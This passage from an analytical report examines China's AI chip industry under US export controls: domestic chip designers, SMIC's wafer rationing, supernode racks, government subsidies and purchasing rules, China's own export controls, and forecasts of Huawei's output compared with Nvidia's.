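| Biren | SMIC N+2 | BIRENSUPA, its own | BR166, two dies with HBM2E |
| Hygon | reportedly SMIC N+2 | DTK, close to AMD's ROCm | DCU series |

Most of the manufacturing entries come from TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), which describes the companies' high-end products in general. The companies rarely confirm who makes a particular chip.

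Cambricon, Kunlunxin and T-Head build processors specifically for AI. These chips use most of their area for matrix arithmetic and leave out the circuits for drawing images. Designers can match the hardware closely to neural networks, but customers have to learn a new programming system, as they do with Ascend.

Cambricon's slow progress shows how much a designer loses without newer factories. TSMC made Cambricon's Siyuan 290 at 7 nm in 2021. SMIC began volume production of the Siyuan 590 in 2024 on N+2, also a 7 nm-class process. TrendForce estimates that the 590 is only 15% to 20% faster than the 290, thanks to better memory and more computing units. In December 2025 its successor, the 690, was still in testing and looked likely to reach mass production in the second half of 2026.

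T-Head publishes more about its chips. In *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, Peddie reports that the M890 does 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does slightly fewer, at 547 trillion, and both chips have 144 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's announcements omit the memory bandwidth, so outsiders can't estimate the chip's speed in decode. The M890 is three times as fast as T-Head's previous chip, the 810E, which TrendForce describes as comparable to the H20. IDC counts each M890 and each 810E as one card, despite the difference in speed.

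Alibaba has shipped 560,000 chips across the whole Zhenwu series, according to 钟 (2026), in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*, though Peddie gives that number for the M890 alone. IDC's counts cover about 400,000 of the 560,000, from January 2025 to June 2026. Alibaba has moved up its next chip, the V900, from the third quarter of 2027 to the first. 赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, reports that it has 216 gigabytes of memory and three times the M890's performance. Alibaba's announcement doesn't specify the number format for that comparison, so part of the gain may come from lower precision.

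Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Hygon make general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs), as Nvidia does. These chips can handle scientific computing as well as AI. Moore Threads also sells graphics cards for PCs.

These companies are small next to Nvidia even in China. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC counted 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026, which leaves just under a million GPUs. AMD and all the Chinese GPU makers together account for only about 300,000 of those, and Nvidia accounts for the rest.

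Moore Threads lists a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for the S5000 and about 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8. Huawei's 950PR matches it on both specifications and has more memory. Moore Threads' revenue grew 147% to 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, and its loss almost disappeared, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). MetaX began mass production of the C600 in May on what it calls an entirely domestic manufacturing process. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the C600's successor, the C700, is still in development.

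### Rival supernodes

Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 puts 128 M890 chips in one rack, whereas Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 32 chips in each computing rack. *平头哥真武芯片与阿里云磐久超节点服务器入选2026 WAIC“镇馆之宝”* (徐, 2026) gives the speed of each chip's links as 800 gigabytes per second and the rack's total bandwidth as on the order of a petabit per second. The two figures agree, since 128 × 800 gigabytes is 0.82 petabits. The AL128 does about 77 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, but it has 18.4 terabytes of memory, a third more than the Nvidia rack.

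The rack's 128 chips may not all communicate equally well. Yicai's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* says T-Head's switch chip connects 64 processors at full bandwidth, and Alibaba's cloud service also rents the M890 in groups of 64. Alibaba says one such group can serve a model with 10 trillion parameters. The group's 9.2 terabytes of memory could hold the model's weights at 4 bits each (5 terabytes) but not at 8 bits (10 terabytes). The largest models it has actually served, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 钟. T-Head plans to connect over a thousand V900 chips at full bandwidth.

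Sugon, a server maker and Hygon's largest shareholder, announced the scaleX640 in November 2025. It connects 640 accelerators and cools them in a liquid that boils to carry away heat. Sugon combined 16 of these machines into a cluster of 10,240 accelerators with more than 5 exaFLOPS, or roughly 0.5 petaFLOPS per accelerator. Sugon didn't specify the number format for this figure, so the machine can't be properly compared with Huawei's.

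Sugon and Alibaba both advertise openness, but they mean different things by it. Sugon says the scaleX640 accepts several brands of accelerator, and Hygon has offered its link protocol to other manufacturers. Alibaba also said its rack could take different chips, but the M890 version relies on T-Head's switches and Alibaba's ALink architecture. Huawei has published the UnifiedBus specification. None of these links has become a common standard among Chinese designers, so a customer who changes chips may also have to replace the network.

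### Dividing up SMIC's wafers

Liang and Li report that about 15 companies want 7 nm-class wafers from SMIC. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials were directing SMIC's limited output towards Huawei.

SMIC doesn't publish how much capacity each customer gets. The most detailed account, 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, is by a columnist who gives few sources. It reports that Huawei has 43% of N+2 capacity, or 15,000 wafers a month, under a five-year contract, while Cambricon has 9% to 11%, or 3,000 to 4,000 wafers, and T-Head has 5% to 8%. These shares imply a total of about 35,000 wafers a month, but the article puts capacity at 70,000 by the end of 2026. Another passage gives Cambricon's share as 14%.

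Cambricon's sales also cast doubt on the quotas. With a die the size of the 910C's and a 20% yield, each wafer would produce 16 working dies, so a quota of 3,000 wafers a month would supply 576,000 dies a year, or 288,000 every six months. Cambricon sold about 100,000 cards in the first half of 2026. Its real quota may be much smaller, or it may lack the memory to finish the chips.

A rough estimate of demand suggests that SMIC's capacity is tight. Huawei's AI chips need about 8,000 wafers a month, as calculated in the section on SMIC. The other Chinese designers shipped about 680,000 cards in the first half of 2026, assuming AMD's share was 4%. At 16 dies per wafer, they would need about 7,000 wafers a month if each chip had one die and 14,000 if each had two. These figures are probably too high, because some of the cards used smaller dies or came from foreign factories.

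Phone chips add to the demand. Ten million Kirin 9030 Pros a year would take about 2,700 wafers a month, and the same number of stacked Kirin 9050 Pros about 6,000. Together, these uses could easily take up all the capacity in Nikkei's estimate of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, but they would fall well short of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. The reports of rationing therefore fit the lower figures better, though server processors and car chips also use these wafers.

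Huawei's priority for factory capacity makes it hard for rivals to grow even when they have customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reports that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but its first-half sales were only a fifth of that. The 钛媒体 columnist writes that ByteDance bought chips from a much smaller designer, Iluvatar CoreX, because Huawei couldn't deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply.

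Scarcity also raises prices. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is almost twice the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed. At the new price, a customer pays about six times as much as with Nvidia's B300 for the same amount of FP4 arithmetic, and almost twice as much for the same memory bandwidth.

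The shortage of advanced chipmaking capacity is unlikely to ease before the second half of 2027. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, quotes an analyst who says foundries have already allocated most of their advanced capacity for the first half of that year. A supply-chain source expects Huawei to remain the largest supplier of Chinese AI chips in 2027, with T-Head second. SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and slowed its engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders. Designers need engineering wafers to test new chips, so this could delay the next generation. Pan and Baptista (2026) report in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* that some machines take more than 24 months to arrive, so new equipment won't help quickly either.

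### Samsung and smaller designs

Before they began competing for capacity at SMIC, several designers changed their chips to keep access to TSMC. In 2022 Biren lowered the advertised link speed of its BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, just under the US limit of 600. Reuters reported in 2024 that MetaX and Enflame, another Chinese designer, had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC. These firms reduced performance to comply with US rules, much as Nvidia did with the H20.

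TSMC tightened its checks in late 2024, after its die was found in a Huawei processor. Kunlunxin relied mainly on Samsung and is now moving production to SMIC, according to 钛媒体. MetaX linked several smaller chips that it could make with older technology, which uses much more electricity, according to TrendForce's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Makers of car and server chips adjusted their designs to stay below the 30-billion-transistor limit for foreign foundries.

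The BIS rule of November 2026 ended that option for companies based in China. They now need either an advance ruling from BIS that a chip is not controlled or a licence for the foundry. 郑 cites market reports that TSMC has paused affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below, and that Samsung has told some customers it has paused orders for chips awaiting review. TSMC declined to comment. Some Chinese designers are still trying to get a quota at Samsung, whose checks are reportedly less strict.

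The rule could hurt AI chip designers even if they already use SMIC, because makers of phone, car and optical-network chips may now want SMIC's wafers too. Investors seem to have expected this. On the day the rule took effect, Enflame's shares fell 20% and MetaX's fell almost 15%, although MetaX has a domestic manufacturer for its C600 chip.

Moving a chip from TSMC to SMIC takes months. Each foundry has its own design rules, so engineers have to redraw the layout, pay for new masks, make a trial batch and have customers test it. Hua Hong's new 7 nm line is still too small to take many of these orders.

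### Chips that avoid 7 nm

Some Chinese engineers want to avoid competing for advanced factory capacity by using older processes. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, proposed bonding 18 nm DRAM directly onto 14 nm logic. He claimed a speed of 120 trillion operations per second and an efficiency of 2 trillion operations per second per watt, which implies a power draw of 60 watts. He said such chips could rival Nvidia's 4 nm processors.

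If the figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, eight of these chips would match one H100 and use about 500 watts instead of 700. That would be remarkable for a process that fits only about a quarter as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's N+3. At 2 trillion operations per second per watt, each operation can use only half a picojoule, including the energy for moving data. Fetching one 16-bit number from off-chip memory takes 325 to 650 picojoules, according to figures in Patel and Singh's survey. The claim therefore depends on very short connections to memory, or on reusing each number hundreds of times after fetching it.

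Bonding DRAM on top of a processor could provide a lot of bandwidth. With connections 10 micrometres apart, a square millimetre has room for 10,000. If a tenth of them carried data at 1 gigabit per second, a 400-square-millimetre chip could read 50 terabytes per second, more than 12 times as much as an Ascend 950DT. But one layer of DRAM that size would hold only about 11 gigabytes, even at the density of CXMT's HBM3E dies. Storing DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits would take 61 such chips, compared with five 950DTs. Heat from the processor would also make the DRAM lose its stored charge faster.

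Computing in memory goes further and does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. In the analogue version:

1. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which determines how easily current flows through it.
2. It applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows of a grid of cells.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance.
4. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number.

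The grid thus multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step without moving any weights. In October 2025 a team at Peking University reported in *Nature Electronics* that its resistive-memory chips could solve matrix equations with 24-bit precision. The team projected up to 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors on larger matrices, but it took its measurements on 16-by-16 ones. A language model mostly multiplies matrices rather than solving equations, and DeepSeek-V3's matrices are 7,168 numbers wide. Attention is also a poor fit for these chips, because its stored data changes with every token and the memory cells are slow to rewrite.

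Dataflow chips use ordinary digital circuits. A compiler spreads the model over many small processing units, and results pass directly from one unit to the next instead of returning to main memory. Tsingmicro, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, sells dataflow chips. The American company Groq provides better evidence of what these chips can do when made with an older manufacturing process. Its 14 nm chip has 230 megabytes of on-chip memory that it can read at 80 terabytes per second. In early 2024, Groq generated about 300 tokens per second for each user with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

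That system needed 576 chips. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2,900 to store its weights at 8 bits, and more for the key-value cache. No one seems to have independently measured how the Chinese alternatives perform on a current large language model. Designs at 14 nm would also avoid only part of the shortage, since US equipment controls cover 14 nm plants too.

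## How the Chinese government steers demand, money and exports

Chinese officials direct much of SMIC's scarce capacity towards Huawei, and influence who buys Chinese chips and who pays for new factories. The government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US controls. Since the controls began, it has spent more on building it and has increasingly pressed companies to buy Chinese chips even when imported ones are better.

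### Self-reliance before the controls

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for the chip industry. Its goals were mass production at 14 or 16 nm by 2020 and an advanced international level in the main parts of the industry by 2030. That September the government started a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with 138.7 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, the State Council's industrial plan of May 2015, set a target of 70% domestic supply for core components and key materials by 2025.

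The results were poor. The research firm IC Insights estimated that Chinese-owned companies made only about 6% of the chips China used in 2020. HSMC, a foundry in Wuhan with a planned investment of over 100 billion yuan, collapsed without producing any chips commercially. Chinese customers also had little reason to buy from local suppliers while they could get better parts abroad. Even Huawei had TSMC make its best chips.

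The controls therefore didn't cause the policy, but they probably explain why companies began to cooperate with it. They may also have made the government more generous. It started a second fund of 204 billion yuan in October 2019, five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. In August 2020 it offered qualifying chipmakers at 28 nm or below a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax. The third fund, started in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). It might have been larger than the second anyway, so its size is weak evidence about the effect of the October 2022 rules.

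### Money for factories and chip designers

The finance ministry is the third fund's largest shareholder, and six state-owned banks put up about a third of the capital. The fund can target particular gaps because it buys shares in companies. In September 2025, for example, one of its sub-funds agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan in a Piotech subsidiary that makes hybrid-bonding machines, the kind that LogicFolding depends on.

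City governments use subsidies and targets to increase demand for domestic chips. Under a 2024 plan, Beijing's city government subsidises companies that buy domestic GPUs to provide AI computing, and aims for entirely domestic hardware and software in the city's AI data centres by 2027. Shanghai set a 2025 target of more than 50% domestic chips in new AI data centres.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting the power bills of large data centres by up to half if they used domestic chips. CloudMatrix384 uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, so with half-price electricity its power would cost only 15% more than the Nvidia system's at full price for the same work. But at $56 per megawatt-hour after the discount, the operator would save only about $274,000 per machine each year, less than 4% of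 the price of the machine's chips if each costs $20,000.

Chip designers have raised money on the stock market. Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025, and MetaX raised about 4.2 billion yuan there two weeks later. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX followed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising HK$5.6 billion and HK$3.7 billion. Most of this money came from investors, but the state decides how quickly a company may list in Shanghai. The exchange's listing committee approved Moore Threads 88 days after accepting its application, which is unusually fast. The securities regulator had eased the rules for unprofitable technology companies in June 2025.

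Moore Threads' shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading. After the US rule of November 2026, investors became more selective. On 25 November Biren fell 24.7% and Iluvatar CoreX 18.5%, and both they and MetaX closed at their lowest prices since listing, according to 郑. Days later, shares in packaging, materials and equipment suppliers jumped. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that the packaging company SJ Semiconductor rose by the daily limit of 20% on 30 November. Investors apparently expect domestic factories to gain from the controls but doubt that the smaller chip designers will get enough wafers from them.

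### Rules on who may buy foreign chips

The strictest purchasing rule that journalists have described applies to data centres with state funding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new projects with any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. The government hasn't published this guidance. The Financial Times reported a month later that an official procurement list for government bodies and state-owned companies now included AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

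State buyers still buy some Nvidia products. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is on the US Entity List, included Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark computers in a 2026 procurement notice, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国列管的“济南超算中心” 今年仍采购英伟达AI产品* (2026). The RTX 5090 is a gaming card and the DGX Spark is a desktop machine, so the purchase doesn't show that state-funded data centres still install Nvidia's large accelerators.

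The government has mostly used pressure to steer private companies. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Over the following weeks, according to press reports, officials asked companies to justify their H20 orders and discouraged them from using the chip, especially for government work. In September, the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China.

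Beijing was less consistent about the H200. In December 2025, Reuters reported that officials were considering requiring buyers to purchase a fixed ratio of domestic chips with every H200. In January, customs officers initially refused to let the chip in. Later that month, Reuters reported that the government had approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, though it had not yet settled the conditions. In November 2026, the government was withholding approval for another 600,000 in Hong Kong.

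Those 600,000 chips could together provide about 593 exaFLOPS of 16-bit computing power. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 totaled at most 430 exaFLOPS, even if every card was a 910C. Beijing was therefore keeping out more computing power than China's leading chip designer had supplied in six months.

### Coordinating the suppliers

The government also wants chip factories to buy Chinese machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that another unpublished rule requires companies applying to build new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment will be domestic. Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are often not good enough.

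Huawei organises much of the work to close those gaps. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, reportedly told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Its partners reportedly include the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure, both backed by Shenzhen's city government. BIS added both to the Entity List in December 2024. Reuters also reported that Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes behind China's EUV prototype.

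This arrangement gives toolmakers a demanding customer that can test their machines on real products. It also gives Huawei influence over suppliers that its competitors need, which may be one reason Alibaba is investing in a supply chain for its own chips.

Chips and AI were already priorities in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee went further and called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. It also called for a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The recommendations contain no numerical targets for chips. In August 2025 the State Council had promised support for AI chips, their software and very large computing clusters.

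### Better models now or better chips later

Model developers want the best chips available, because they can lose their position if they are delayed by a few months. Chipmakers need large, reliable orders, because factories improve their yields by making more wafers and software improves when more people use it. If Tencent buys Nvidia chips, Huawei loses both the revenue and the bug reports. But if the government forces a developer to use Huawei's Ascend chips too early, the developer may lose months, as DeepSeek reportedly did when its training run failed.

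Until November 2026, companies could manage this conflict more easily by renting chips abroad. They could train models on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and run them on Chinese chips at home. The new US rule has largely blocked that overseas training.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the restrictions affected both rented and self-built computing capacity, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). In *小微日活3000万*, a commentary on the call, 卫夕指北 (2026) notes that Tencent had released a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months since April, a pace that the expected delay to the next one interrupts. Tencent was also withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for.

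Tencent had spent heavily to secure that capacity. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments for computing. The prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion), a quarter of the third Big Fund's capital. If companies like Tencent redirect even part of such spending to Chinese suppliers, they could soon matter more to the industry than the fund does.

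Running models is less of a problem. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company could now run them very efficiently on a surprisingly small number of domestic chips. Lau expects domestic suppliers to gradually take over more of the work and eventually catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Alibaba develops AI models and designs chips. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and reduce its capital spending somewhat. TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Alibaba will still invest more in domestic chips and their supply chain, peaking in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Alibaba's cloud revenue had just grown 53% in a year, but Wu said the growth target might fall to between 30% and 45%, according to 凤凰网's *阿里三季度财报* (2026).

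顾 (2026) reports in *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* that Alibaba expects to get most of its additional AI computing power from its own T-Head chips from 2027. Wu also said that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Alibaba sells T-Head's chips through its cloud, so he has an interest in saying this, but the company is also relying on them for its own expansion. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes both companies as relying on domestic suppliers for future growth.

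Smaller developers have fewer options. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals. DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

These waits weaken the case for keeping the H200 out. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so blocking imports won't increase its output until SMIC and the memory makers add capacity. Until then, the policy mainly raises prices and slows model developers. The best argument for the policy is that factories take years to pay for themselves, so their owners may invest less if they fear that Washington will allow Nvidia back into the market. Developers would also have less reason to keep rewriting their software for Ascend if Nvidia returned.

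### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China first used its own export controls against the chip controls in July 2023, weeks before the Dutch rules on DUV machines took effect, when it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in power electronics, radar and lasers. It is also the largest producer of germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory.

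Advanced processors consist mostly of silicon, so these bans did little to stop TSMC or Nvidia. Rare earths gave China more leverage, because cars, weapons and chipmaking machines use rare earth magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. The United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software that July, after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets.

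In October 2025 China announced a much broader rule, modelled on the US foreign direct product rule. It would have required Chinese licences for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have decided case by case on exports for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with 256 or more layers, and the machines that make them. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the rule for a year. It also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, but kept the licence requirements.

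### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final list, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or sell control of its owner to foreigners, but registering does not give them an export licence.

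The change-of-control provision resembles the case of Manus, a developer of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by the American company Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) argues that the case helped shape the new rules.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft item by item. Companies would need a licence to export:

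- models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank in the world's top ten;
- advanced AI agents, for example systems in which at least 60 agents work at once;
- designs for AI chips at 14 nm or below, and advanced packaging technology;
- technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators.

The cluster item includes fast links between chips, communication scheduling, methods for continuing a training run after a fault, and ways to combine different kinds of chip, according to 荣. Huawei uses these techniques to make up for weaker processors. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the chip item includes designs for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer or on top of each other. The chip item would therefore probably apply to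 LogicFolding when Huawei brings it to Ascend. The government would ban all exports of models trained on what it calls "core data".

The United States used the same model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its own control on model weights, which it issued in January 2025 and has since rescinded. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about a tenth as much computation, but some Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters.

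The draft's exemptions are broad. It does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or products made with the listed technologies. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also promised nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and sending chip designs to foreign factories.

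Without that last exception, a Chinese designer would need a full Chinese licence each time it sent TSMC a 14 nm AI chip design, in addition to the American approval TSMC already needs. Huawei could still sell supernodes abroad, because they are finished products. 荣 expects exporters to need a licence for the complete plan for a computing centre with 10,000 or more accelerators, or for the source code of its management software. Three Atlas 960E supernodes would be enough to exceed 10,000 accelerators.

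The ministry says the revision is routine and doesn't target any country. It says one aim is safety, since criminals could use AI to write malware and attack power grids or other infrastructure. Chinese commentators add commercial and diplomatic motives. A professor quoted by Global Times wants to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology, and 荣 calls the list a bargaining chip in international negotiations on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI earlier in the year about a stricter policy, which might have restricted foreign access to China's most advanced models.

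### Selling Ascend chips abroad

The United States has tried to keep Huawei's AI chips out of other countries. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies in any country could violate US export controls by using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation. It reasoned that the foreign direct product rule probably covered these chips. The warning softened an earlier BIS announcement that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls.

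China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might break Chinese law. A data-centre operator in a third country could therefore face American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them because of the American warning.

A week after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older 910Bs to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed any deals.

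Huawei has kept trying to sell its AI chips abroad, and showed its Atlas 950 supernode in Barcelona in March 2026. The US rule of November 2026 may help it find customers, because many buyers in South-East Asia and Brazil now need an American licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. But exporting Ascend chips leaves fewer for Chinese developers who already wait more than a year for them.

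## How much the responses make up for and whether the controls work

Huawei and its suppliers have found a partial substitute for almost everything the controls blocked them from getting. The energy figure below compares CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The wafer figure compares Huawei's first folded phone chip with its flat predecessor.

| Response | Makes up for | Main cost | Still depends on |
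|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-patterning | EUV machines | more steps, more defects | imported DUV machines |
| Several dies per package | large dies | packaging losses, slow links between dies | memory stacks |
| LogicFolding | denser transistors | about 1.7 times the wafer area per working transistor | wafer bonders, new design software |
| Huawei's and CXMT's memory | Korean HBM | lower speed or low yields | Chinese DRAM makers |
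| Supernodes | faster chips | 2.3 times the energy per operation | several times as many dies and memory stacks |
| CANN and custom kernels | CUDA | engineers' time | developers willing to switch |
| Leaner models | memory and arithmetic | redesign with each model generation | nothing scarce, but competitors can copy them |

Only the factories and memory makers can add chips. Supernodes and software get more work out of existing chips, but only up to a limit. The Shenzhen team that nearly tripled its training speed with better software can't do so again, because its model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) is already 34% and can't go above 100%.

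Using Huawei's chips more efficiently can do little to close the gap with Nvidia in total computing power. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, mostly by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. If every Huawei Ascend chip ran at its full theoretical speed, which no chip does, and every Nvidia chip ran at 35% of its own, Huawei's chips would still do only 11% as much work as Nvidia's.

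Larger supernodes also give diminishing returns. CloudMatrix384 lets all its chips communicate at full speed at once, but Epoch AI says Huawei can't do this with the 8,192 chips in its planned Atlas 950, which are grouped into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip may have to queue on shared links. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows communication.

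### How much computing power Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output generally follow this calculation:

chips = the smaller of (wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip) and (chips that the memory supply can equip)

computing power = chips × performance per chip

In the baseline forecast by Patel and colleagues, SMIC uses at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies, or 240,000 a year. At 50 good Ascend 950 dies per wafer, the figure from the section on SMIC, that makes 12 million dies, enough for 6 million chips. The wafer figure is generous, since Nikkei estimated all of China's advanced capacity at below 20,000 wafers a month. But even half as many wafers would provide enough silicon for 3 million chips, twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make.

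Memory therefore sets the limit, and Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory available for each chip. The last column here is a recalculation from the chips' specifications, which gives Epoch AI's total:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
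| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Several of these inputs are weak. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something like phone memory, partly from a purported photo in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. It estimates smuggling by converting unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and calls the resulting figures highly speculative. The CXMT figure is probably too high as well, but even if Huawei made none of those 240,000 chips, its total would only fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, lowering its share of Nvidia's total from 3.8% to 3.3%.

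Forecasts also disagree most about memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall from 805,000 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smugglers or CXMT supplied the missing memory. But IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of 2026 alone. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei avoided the fall largely by building half its chips without HBM.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think-tank, assumed one million Huawei chips in 2026 in the median case and two million in the high case.

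| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, if memory ran short | about 300,000 | about 1% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4%, at most 6% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | about 4% |

The 1% in the first row uses Epoch AI's total for Nvidia. The chip counts differ almost sevenfold, but Huawei's share is in the low single digits in every forecast.

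Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more than computing power for generating answers. The Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate would together read about 3.9 million terabytes per second, as much as 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's chips have the bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, so Huawei's total would be between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's computing power, which still leaves China's total at around 5% of Nvidia's. China's share of world output is lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply AI chips.

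Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and which shortage would hold it back:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined | about 200 times | about 100 times |

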